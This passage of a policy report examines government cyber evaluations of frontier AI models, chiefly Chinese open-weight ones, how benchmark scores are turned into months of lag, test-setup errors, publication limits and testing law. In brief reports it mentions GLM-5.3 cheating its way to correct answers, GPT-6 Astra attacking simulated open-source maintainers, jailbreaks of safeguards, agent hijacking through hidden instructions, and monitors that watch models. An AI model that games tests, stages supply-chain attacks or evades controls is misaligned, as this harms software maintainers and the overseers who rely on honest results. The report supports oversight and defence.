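The next three assessments came within about ten weeks and put more weight on hacking. GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, came out in June 2026. CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at that point, similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. In hacking it was similar to Opus 4.6, which was four months older. It scored lower than the newest American models on ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon benchmark in which models try to exploit 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. GLM-5.2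 scored 21%, Opus 4.8 38%, GPT-5.5 41% and Claude Mythos Preview 57%.

Britain and the United States then jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. They published their results on 23 July, a week after the model's launch and four days before Moonshot's planned deadline for releasing the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) says that the way the model was hosted limited the testers to a selection of cyber tests. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench. The best American models averaged 76.2%, according to ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*. On average, those models achieved arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target, on 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 never did.

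On The Last Ones, the 32-step range, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 finished the range in one of ten attempts. The two institutes gave their overall estimate of Kimi K3's cyber ability a wide margin of error because they based it only on ExploitBench.

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August, less than a month after Kimi K3. It held back the weights for two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* by Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026). In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.3 scored about 9.8 out of 16, or 61%, on ExploitBench, counting the best of three tries at each flaw.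 That is slightly above the 57% CAISI had reported for Mythos Preview in July, though the scores may not be comparable if Mythos Preview had fewer tries.

Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 could achieve arbitrary code execution, which Kimi K3 could not. GLM-5.3 succeeded on 7 of the 41 flaws, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news report. The institute pointed out that the test runs V8 alone, without the browser's other defences, and that the model's training data may have included write-ups of the flaws.

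Longer attacks were harder for GLM-5.3. It completed 3 of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once in tests by the security company Irregular, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, but the leading closed models did better.

### How to turn a score into months

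In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that recent open-weight models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months in hacking. AISI's internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had found a gap of 6 to 10 months. AISI compares open models with closed ones, while CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones. The results are currently similar because the best open-weight models are Chinese, but a strong American open-weight release would make them differ.

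For each open model, AISI finds the closed model that performed about as well and counts the months between their release dates. It gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier.

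V4 Pro did worse on The Last Ones than the headline suggests. It fell below Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not the best hacking model even then, so its lag on that range was more than seven months. AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence, partly because it can't tell whether a model got stuck for lack of hacking skill or because it struggled to keep a long plan going.

Another way to estimate the lag is to compare time horizons and divide the gap by the speed of progress:

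lag = d × log₂(H₁ / H₂)

H₁ is the time horizon of the best model, H₂ is that of the model behind it, and d is the time the frontier horizon takes to double. If the second model's horizon is a quarter of the first's and the frontier horizon doubles every four months, the lag is 4 × log₂(4) = 8 months.

Each input can change the estimated lag a lot. If the trailing model's horizon on a different set of tasks is half the leader's, the lag is four months. With the original tasks and a doubling time of eight months, the lag is 16 months. AISI's own estimates of the doubling time for cyber tasks have ranged from eight months to 4.7, so disagreement of this size is realistic.

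The compute budget affects both the horizons and the doubling time. Suppose a larger token cap lengthens the leader's horizon from 2 hours to 14, and the other model's from 30 minutes to 2 hours. The leader's horizon is then seven times as long as the other model's, up from four times, which gives a lag of 11 months if the doubling time is still four months. But the trend is steeper at the higher cap. If it is 60% steeper, as AISI found for recent models, the doubling time falls to 2.5 months and the lag falls to seven months. An analyst who raised the cap but kept the old doubling time would overstate the lag by four months.

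AISI's matching method avoids this error because it doesn't need a doubling time. When AISI repeated the comparison with 50 million tokens and its full set of 96 tasks, each open model matched the same closed one as before. That is good evidence that the token cap did not produce the result for short tasks. However, matching is coarse because it can only give model release dates. It also ignores how long a company held a finished model before releasing it.

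The narrowing since 2025 is plausible but not firmly established, because it rests on two recent models and the older range comes from tests that AISI has not published in detail. A shorter lag in months can also go with a larger gap in ability. A model eight months behind has half the leader's horizon if the frontier horizon doubles every eight months, but a model six months behind has only about a third if it doubles every four.

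Months are still the more useful measure for defenders. AISI treats the lag as preparation time, in which companies can use the best closed models to fix their systems before criminals get similar abilities without safeguards. In July it cautioned that its figure did not predict whether open models would repeat the jump Mythos Preview made in April. GLM-5.3's ExploitBench results suggest that an open model had roughly caught up with Mythos Preview at writing exploits by August, about four months later.

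Lower prices can shorten that preparation time further. AISI estimates that, at advertised prices, one full run on the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker could run V4 Pro about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus. Repeated runs help if the attack sometimes works, but not if the model gets stuck at the same step every time.

### Benchmarks and unequal set-ups

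DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about two months behind the frontier, level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, while CAISI's put it eight months behind. Much of the difference comes from the choice of benchmarks, since DeepSeek's report left out the private programming test, the hacking challenges and the abstract-reasoning puzzles on which V4 Pro did worst.

CAISI says that it committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not drop those on which the Chinese model did well. Developers also could not easily have trained on two of the nine. The advance commitment is a strong answer to the charge of cherry-picking, but it doesn't prove that the original selection was balanced. CAISI built several of the tests itself, and outsiders can't inspect PortBench.

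Agreement with other testers is better evidence for CAISI's estimate of GLM-5.2. AISI, using its own tasks, also found the model's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* rated the model similar to GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, though GLM-5.2 succeeded at none of Irregular's longest tasks. The estimate therefore doesn't seem to depend much on CAISI's choice of tests.

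The test set-up is a bigger problem. In its first test of GLM-5.3, Japan's institute got an average score of 0.61 out of 16, well below the older GLM-5.2's score. The records showed that GLM-5.3 had never submitted its code for scoring on 32 of the 41 tasks. The institute then changed three settings in the software that connects the model to the task, mostly to do with whether the model could see its earlier reasoning, and the score rose to 8.34.

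| ExploitBench score, as a share of the maximum | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's institute, first set-up | 17.5% | 3.8% | 32.6% |
| Japan's institute, corrected set-up | 21.0% | 52.1% | not rerun |
| CAISI | 21.4% | about 61% (best of three tries) | 38.1% |
| Z.ai | not reported | about 54% (three runs combined) | not reported |

If a government had published the first Japanese score, it would have told its companies that the new model was less dangerous than the old one. The corrected comparison is still uneven, because the institute improved the set-up for the two Chinese models but kept its earlier result for Opus 4.8.

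CAISI takes several precautions against this kind of mistake. It uses the developer's recommended settings, gives all models the same agent software and token budgets, and checks that it can reproduce some of the developer's published scores. For GLM-5.2 it also used a mathematics prompt from Z.ai; scores were 5–10% lower without it. CAISI's ExploitBench score for GLM-5.3 is higher than Z.ai's own, although *GLM-5.3* describes a scoring rule that also combined the model's successes over three runs. This counts against the suspicion that CAISI tries to make Chinese models look weak.

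Giving models the same prompts, software and token budgets can still put one at a disadvantage. AISI acknowledges that it didn't tune its set-up for the open models and probably underestimated them slightly. Cheating can also raise a model's scores, and *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that this happened in Irregular's tests.

Safeguards are harder to compare. CAISI tested the American models as the public gets them, with the companies' filters on, but ran the Chinese models on its own servers without any added filters. Z.ai's own service might be better protected. The set-up is reasonable for judging what a criminal can do, since a criminal can download the model and run it the same way, but it would be an unfair test of how responsibly Z.ai runs its service.

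### Evaluation as part of a trade rivalry

CAISI's first DeepSeek report covered price, popularity and politics as well as technical results. It said that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did, and that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, used the report to announce that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous.

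These measures cover different things. A company choosing a model may want to know whether it censors political answers, but censorship doesn't make a model more useful to a hacker, and a model's popularity isn't evidence of either. The political test also counts only one party's narratives, so a model that repeated another government's propaganda could get a good score. Results vary by language as well, and Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English.

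The centre argues that buyers need an independent check on what developers report, and that censorship and weak security put application developers, consumers and national security at risk. The argument is strongest for agent hijacking, in which hidden instructions in an email or document take over an AI agent. In the first report, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on American models. This finding matters to any business that gives an agent access to its email, wherever the model comes from.

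Later reports are more restrained, and some of their results are unfavorable to American companies. In 2025, CAISI reported that an American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, but in 2026 it found V4 Pro cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. It also found that no publicly available hijacking attack worked on GLM-5.2. The GLM-5.2 assessment doesn't measure political content, and the joint report on Kimi K3 covers only hacking.

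Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026) cited a Reuters report that the White House was drafting plans to make countries pick a side in the AI competition with China. It isn't obvious which result would best suit that policy, since a long lag supports Lutnick's boast and a short one supports calls for tougher measures against Chinese companies. The more realistic danger is that officials will quote whichever figure helps them and leave out how CAISI arrived at it.

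Private companies also have an interest in these comparisons. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, and never worked on Anthropic's own protected models. That may well be right, and it fits CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 refused none of the exploit-writing tasks it was given. But Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so there is good reason to want a government that doesn't sell models to run the same test.

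### What testing can do after release

A developer can't recall a model's weights once they are public, even if a test later finds a problem. It also can't ban malicious users or repair safeguards in copies that other people hold, and anyone with the weights can train the model not to refuse. CAISI therefore treats its jailbreak results for open models as a lower limit on how easily people could misuse them.

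The best time to test an open-weight model is after it launches as an online service but before its developer releases the weights. The two governments published their results on Kimi K3 during this period. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot later released the weights anyway, under a custom licence.

Japan's institute suggests that defenders can still use later tests to decide which software to repair first. When a model exploits a known flaw, a security team would confirm which flaw it used, then check whether the organisation runs the affected version, whether outsiders can reach it, and whether staff have installed the fix. The institute has not tested whether this leads to better priorities. It warns against delaying a repair only because a model failed to exploit the flaw, since attackers can give the model better tools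 or more information.

There is some evidence that the need is real. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that researchers at the security company Dream had found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. But in June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quoted a researcher who thought that most attackers still lacked the skill to use AI at scale.

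Open weights also give testers full access to a model that doesn't change, which they rarely get with closed models. Other institutes can repeat a test on exactly the same weights. Japan's institute did this with GLM-5.2, and its corrected score came within half a point of CAISI's. Governments can also retrain an open-weight model to find out what an attacker could turn it into. CAISI did not do this with GLM-5.2. It tested the model as Z.ai released it, with its trained refusals in place, so the results don't show what the model could do if a determined attacker retrained it.

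Retraining can also show whether a developer could have made the weights safer before release. In October 2026, AISI published a study of open-weight protein models whose developers had removed dangerous material from the training data. The filtering worked and left other abilities largely intact, but further training could undo some of the protection.

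## How results reach developers, officials and the public

Government testers who find a weakness in a closed model usually tell the developer first, because the developer can fix the model even after release. They also brief officials and publish part of what they find. It is often hard to tell whether any of this changed a decision, because most of the evidence comes from people who want the testing to look useful.

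### What developers changed

The clearest documented repair was to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses websites on a person's behalf. In 2025, CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in it. An attacker who combined them with an agent-hijacking attack could have taken control of the computer the agent was using, and CAISI's version of the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. That September, Anthropic said it had restructured its safeguards to address a whole class of attack after government testers built a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful conversations.

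AISI's account matches the companies'. In *Our 2025 year in review*, Beaumont (2025), AISI's director at the time, wrote that tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's biological safeguards had revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new routes to universal jailbreaks. Beaumont said the institute had helped to fix critical ones, but did not say how many the companies had repaired. Both the companies and the institute benefit from reporting that tests led to fixes, but the ChatGPT Agent case is still fairly convincing because OpenAI made a specific claim that CAISI could easily have contradicted.

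Repairs also need retesting, since the next attacker may find a way around them. The AI Security Institute (AISI) attacked OpenAI's safeguards for several months in 2025, so its later attempts could test earlier repairs. In July 2026, AISI described similar work on the monitors that AI companies use internally to watch their models. Outsiders never see these monitors, so a private report to the company may be the only way to get a weakness fixed.

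It is harder to tell what AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra changed. Before release, AISI found that the model attacked outside software projects in simulations, and OpenAI included the results in its system card. OpenAI also strengthened its protections by isolating the model more strictly, encrypting saved versions, monitoring everything the model did, and introducing an alignment evaluation that could block internal use.

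But OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* links these measures to the model reaching "Critical", the top level of cyber capability in the company's safety framework. Under the criteria in OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI made this assessment itself, using public and private benchmarks and expert judgement. AISI's simulations may have influenced the new protections, which also cover harmful actions that no user asked for, but OpenAI gives the capability threshold as its reason.

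There is much less evidence that a government test has delayed a release. Beaumont's review lists ten achievements for 2025, none of them a postponed launch. Companies don't have to explain why a launch date moved, so some delays may have gone unannounced. The best-known case of a company holding back a model in 2026 is Anthropic's Mythos Preview. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, Anthropic first gave it to a limited group of organisations to look for security flaws, then released a public version with more safeguards in June. Gizmodo does not connect the limited release with a government test.

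In the United States, developers may also learn less from some future tests. Republican Senator Ted Budd pointed out in a letter that Executive Order 14409 lets the NSA's director decide when to share classified cyber assessments with developers and researchers (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). A company could learn that its model had crossed the threshold without learning enough to act on it.

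### Briefings and the warning to business

Beaumont also reported that AISI had held briefings and exercises with national security partners and other parts of government, so they could plan for new AI capabilities and coordinate faster in a crisis. Outsiders cannot judge what these changed. AISI's work with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helps defend Britain against cyber attacks, is a little more visible. In September 2025 the two published ideas on how people who find weaknesses in AI safeguards should report them, and in spring 2026 they described how defenders could use advanced AI to stay ahead of attackers.

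An open letter to business leaders, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), brought a test result to a much larger audience on 15 April 2026, about a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, and Dan Jarvis, the security minister, wrote that AISI had found the model substantially more capable at cyber offence than any it had previously assessed. They asked companies to discuss cyber risk regularly at board level, obtain the government-backed Cyber Essentials certificate for basic defences, and sign up for the NCSC's free warnings of possible attacks.

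The ministers acknowledged that they would give the same advice about ordinary cyber attacks. AISI's result only made the advice more urgent, which is reasonable because many companies still lack basic protections.

The ministers were less careful with AISI's trend, writing that the capabilities of frontier models were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months before. AISI's published estimate from February was 4.7 months, and it covered only the length of cyber tasks that models could complete, not their capabilities in general. The ministers' figure implies eightfold growth in a year, whereas AISI's implies nearly sixfold. AISI may have given them a newer estimate that included Mythos Preview, but a month later it was still unsure whether that model marked a faster trend.

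The letter shows that ministers can use a test result within days, but not that any company became safer. Comparing how many companies obtained Cyber Essentials before and after April would be better evidence of that, although other news about AI attacks could also have affected the numbers. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, the main legislation Kendall and Jarvis mentioned, was already before Parliament.

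Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister on 4 September in a letter titled *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). OpenAI's incident at Hugging Face prompted the letter, not a government test. She asked how confident the government was that developers were testing their models robustly before release, and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. AISI is well placed to help answer the first question.

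### Testing before the government buys

A government can refuse to buy a model even when it can't make the company fix it. NIST lists an early 2026 agreement between CAISI and the General Services Administration, which handles much of the federal government's purchasing. Under the agreement, CAISI supports the evaluation of AI at the procurement stage for USAi, a platform that gives federal agencies access to AI models.

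This could give a test result practical consequences without a new law, but only if a bad result made agencies less likely to buy the model. NIST's summary of the agreement mentions support for evaluation but doesn't mention a minimum score.

Federal buyers can also penalise a company for reasons unrelated to how its models perform in tests. Gizmodo reported that the administration designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in 2026, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose".

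### The letter to the prime minister

On 29 November 2026, AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell (2026), wrote to the British prime minister, Andy Burnham. At Burnham's request, the institute published the four-page letter the next day. He read two passages from it aloud to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. Byrne (2026) published a transcript of the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. It began with Byrne's question about AI systems that help to build their successors.

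In those passages, de Zoete and Burnikell wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They said that how far this would go was highly uncertain, including whether AI could build more capable AI without human involvement. They believed, again with great uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes another passage, where they warned that no reliable evidence showed current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

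This was a judgement about where AI is heading, which no single test could establish. Other people dropped some of its caution when they repeated it. The Straits Times reported AISI as saying that AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". In Byrne's transcript, those words are Burnham's, added after he finished quoting the letter. In his published statement, Burnham warned that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" and left out the directors' uncertainty.

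The same day, Burnham announced a new Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and an offer to share AISI's expertise with other countries (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). AISI will publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting. Burnham told the committee that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks, possibly from inside the companies.

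The letter doesn't account for all of this. Burnham had promised in September to put AI at the top of the agenda for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The day before the letter was dated, he had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and he told the committee that these and other conversations had also influenced him. The Budget had already provided another £500 million for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. The letter added a warning from the government's own specialists, which Burnham could quote in public.

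A real attack had a more direct effect. In November, the Department for Work and Pensions suffered a cyber attack that the government suspected AI tools had made possible. Burnham then ordered an urgent investigation and a rapid review of every department's cyber defences.

### What the public can read

AISI publishes broad trends as well as results for single models. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* drew on two years of tests, and by the end of 2025 AISI had tested more than 30 models. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, called the report the most robust public evidence yet from a government body of how fast frontier AI was advancing. Her claim is plausible, though AISI is judging its own work.

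Posts about single models can help settle more specific arguments. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported AISI's conclusion that recent gains in cyber capability were not limited to one model family. This was useful to people who suspected that the alarm over Mythos Preview was mostly Anthropic's marketing.

Public posts can also reach people who would never see a private report to a developer. In *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, the security company Socket pointed out that AISI's findings were especially relevant to people who maintain open-source software, because Astra had targeted simulated maintainers. Socket also warned that Astra's better behaviour in OpenAI's own tests did not show that it would respect limits everywhere.

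Institutes withhold many of their results. AISI did not publish its biology results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and CAISI, the American centre, has published even less about American models. NIST announced in May 2026 that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, but only a few had led to a public report on a named model. The joint reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 date from 2024. The later reports on particular models in NIST's list all focus on Chinese models and include American ones for comparison.

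Private evaluators have a similar problem. Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's report on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe.

### The American restrictions of 2026

The first sign of tighter control over the American centre's publications came after its May announcement of testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* reported that the department had removed the announcement from its website without explanation. This is consistent with NIST's list of the centre's news, which goes from an item on DeepSeek V4 Pro to one on GLM-5.2 and does not mention the agreements.

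A week after Executive Order 14409 appeared in June, the Wall Street Journal reported that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented the order. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to Gizmodo's summary of the story. The centre was expected to keep testing models and working with other agencies.

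The centre continued to publish some research after the reported pause, contrary to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News on 8 November, which said that it "has stopped publishing its research". NIST's list includes the centre's assessments of GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 (jointly with AISI) and GLM-5.3, all published between the reported pause and that story. The list also includes guidance on handling incidents during training and testing, and the draft on measuring uplift. In July, Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* on a new NIST programme, outside the centre, for grading models in selected areas.

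A narrower claim, that the centre stopped publishing reports on American models, is harder to check. All three assessments concern Chinese open-weight models, but even before the pause the centre had not published a report devoted to an American model since 2024. The pause may therefore have made little difference, or officials may have blocked reports that were ready. It is also unclear whether officials exempted Chinese models from the start or relaxed the pause after a few weeks.

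Members of Congress from both parties objected. On 30 June, Budd asked Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to let CAISI publish as much of its research as possible. On 13 August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, to explain by 1 September why CAISI had removed documents about the testing agreements, why officials had blocked it from publishing assessments, and why two of its leaders had left. His letter relied on press reports for the claim about blocked assessments, and it also quoted CAISI's July assessment of Kimi K3.

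Khanna's complaint about censorship findings has firmer support. He wrote that the centre had stopped reporting how far Chinese models repeat the party's propaganda, and the reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 did leave this out. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed the centre to research the subject and publish evaluations "as appropriate", so the centre may have been free to stop. But changing what it measures makes its reports harder to compare over time, and an explanation would help readers.

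### How strong the case for secrecy is

Gizmodo reported that the pause came amid fears that criminals could misuse advanced models for cyber attacks or biological weapons. The Next Web reported that several federal officials had questioned whether the government should have early access to models at all, because foreign spies might target it to steal them. The risk of theft is a good reason to protect the models and the government's computers, but it has little to do with whether to publish a score.

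Budd wanted more publication but accepted part of the security case. He agreed that foreign adversaries might steal American technology, or disrupt it by corrupting training data or planting malicious instructions for models to read. He also considered the NSA's expertise critical. He argued that the NSA and CAISI could work together, and that published findings help researchers improve their own tests and help businesses avoid unsafe models.

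There is a strong case for withholding test questions, jailbreak methods and transcripts that show how a model built an attack. Anyone could reuse them, and publishing the questions would spoil the test. The case for withholding overall scores is much weaker. When AISI reported that Mythos Preview had taken over a simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts, defenders learned how seriously to take the model without attackers learning much about how to repeat the attack.

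An attacker can still use a score to choose a model. This worry is greatest for open-weight models, since no company controls who uses them. Yet CAISI continued to publish results for those models, and it called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable of them. If officials only wanted to keep useful information from attackers, they would have had at least as much reason to withhold those rankings as the results for American models whose developers control access. They may have decided that defenders need the warning more when a model can't be recalled. Rivalry with China and American companies' wish for confidentiality could also explain the pattern.

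Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Japan's institute initially gave GLM-5.3 a score far below its real ability because of a fault in the test set-up. When several institutes publish scores for the same model, a result like that stands out. Far fewer people can check a classified score, and the officials who rely on it may have nothing to compare it with.

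## What the law lets governments do with test results

Nobody has to act on a test result, secret or published, unless a law requires it. The result's legal force depends on whether the government can demand access to the model, set a threshold that triggers duties, require the developer to fix a problem, and stop a release. In early December 2026, the European Union had all four powers, while Britain had none designed for frontier AI. The United States had set a threshold, but no law required a developer to do anything when its model crossed it.

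| | United States (Executive Order 14409) | European Union (AI Act) | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand access? | No, developers volunteer it | Yes, Article 92 | No |
| Set a threshold? | Yes, a classified one for cyber capability | Yes, mainly by the computing power used in training | No |
| Require a fix? | No | Yes, Article 93 | No |
| Stop a release? | Not under the order | Yes, Article 93 | No |

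### Executive Order 14409

In section 3 of the order, the White House gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber abilities and a voluntary framework for using it. They had to consult the Commerce Department through NIST, whose centre was already testing models, but the order did not put NIST in charge.

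A developer can start the process by asking the government whether a model still in development counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". The developer helps the government choose these partners, who get early access so they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

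The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the government should see the model well before the public does. Thirty days would be enough for most of the tests described earlier, and is about as long as the 20 business days in the EU's code of practice. But 30 days is the maximum, so a developer that offered two days would still be within the framework.

A bigger weakness is that the process starts only if a developer volunteers. The order gives the NSA no way to examine an unreleased model without the developer's cooperation, and the NSA can't designate an unreleased model it has never seen. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned of gaps if major developers declined to take part, officials defined covered models too narrowly, or the review was too short to find the risks. It also noted that the order relies on existing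 funding.

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finalised the voluntary framework, but it did not disclose the document, the measures it would use or when companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). An official said talks on the next steps were under way (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). Later that month, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the industry the framework covers.

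Another criticism, made in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), is that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside experts to catch mistakes. The paper proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the evaluations. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money. Cleared government agencies would still make the final decision.

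This would be an improvement, since a second team might notice a broken test set-up. But the centres it names work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be less independent of the agency whose work they were checking than of the developers. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, because a company that misses out on early access currently has no standard for challenging the decision.

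The order says that nothing in section 3 authorises compulsory licensing or approval before release, but it doesn't rule out stopping a model by other means. The Congressional Research Service reports that by July 2026 the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, but doesn't name the legal basis. So the American government can evidently act against a model without a testing law. It has no public rule about which test results would justify doing so, or how a developer could object.

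### The bills in Congress

A president can also easily undo an executive order. President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI on his first day back in office. On 25 June 2026, the House science committee advanced a bill by Republican Representative Jay Obernolte that would write CAISI into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). This would make the centre harder to abolish, but funding alone would not give it access to anyone's model.

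The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July, goes much further. It would regulate developers through an under secretary of commerce (Restrepo, 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*). Large developers would have to publish and follow a framework that sets thresholds for catastrophic risk and explains how they assess that risk, protect their models' weights and decide what to release.

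The bill uses computing power and money, not test scores, to decide whom it covers. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to the text published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). According to PolicyRisk, a "large" developer is one that over the previous three years had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. Republican Representative Scott Franklin, one of the sponsors, argued in a statement published by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte that this limits the rules to a handful of companies and spares start-ups. But a company that built a dangerous model for less than $1 billion would escape the heavier duties.

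Very large developers would also have to hire an "independent verification organization", a private auditor licensed by the under secretary. The auditor would have access to unredacted material and judge whether the company's safeguards and governance reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. Developers would have to report serious safety incidents, and penalties for breaking the rules could reach $1 million per violation per day, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026).

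As of September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no progress on the bill since the day it was introduced, when the House sent it to two committees. If the bill hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. The bill would let the government block a model that posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyber attack or a model evading its developer's controls, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend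 on the result. An evaluator who found such a risk would have to report it within 72 hours after completing the assessment. Since the deepest tests take weeks, an evaluator could know about a risk well before having to tell the department.

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares the draft unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act. Under the draft, evaluators would need no licence, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The objection is persuasive because the developer would choose and pay the evaluator, and a rule against payment for good results would not stop it from hiring a firm known for shallow tests.

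To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm that a block would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complained that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. His complaint is fair, although the court would consider the harm of a block only if the department had already shown a risk of mass casualties or enormous damage.

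Hashim argues that the draft could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now, partly because it would prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. He also says its provisions on company security, containment failures and AI that automates AI research are better than the FRONTIER Act's. Anthropic defended the draft as "sensible policies" that it had been advocating since June. After the criticism, its head of federal affairs said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

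### The European Union's powers

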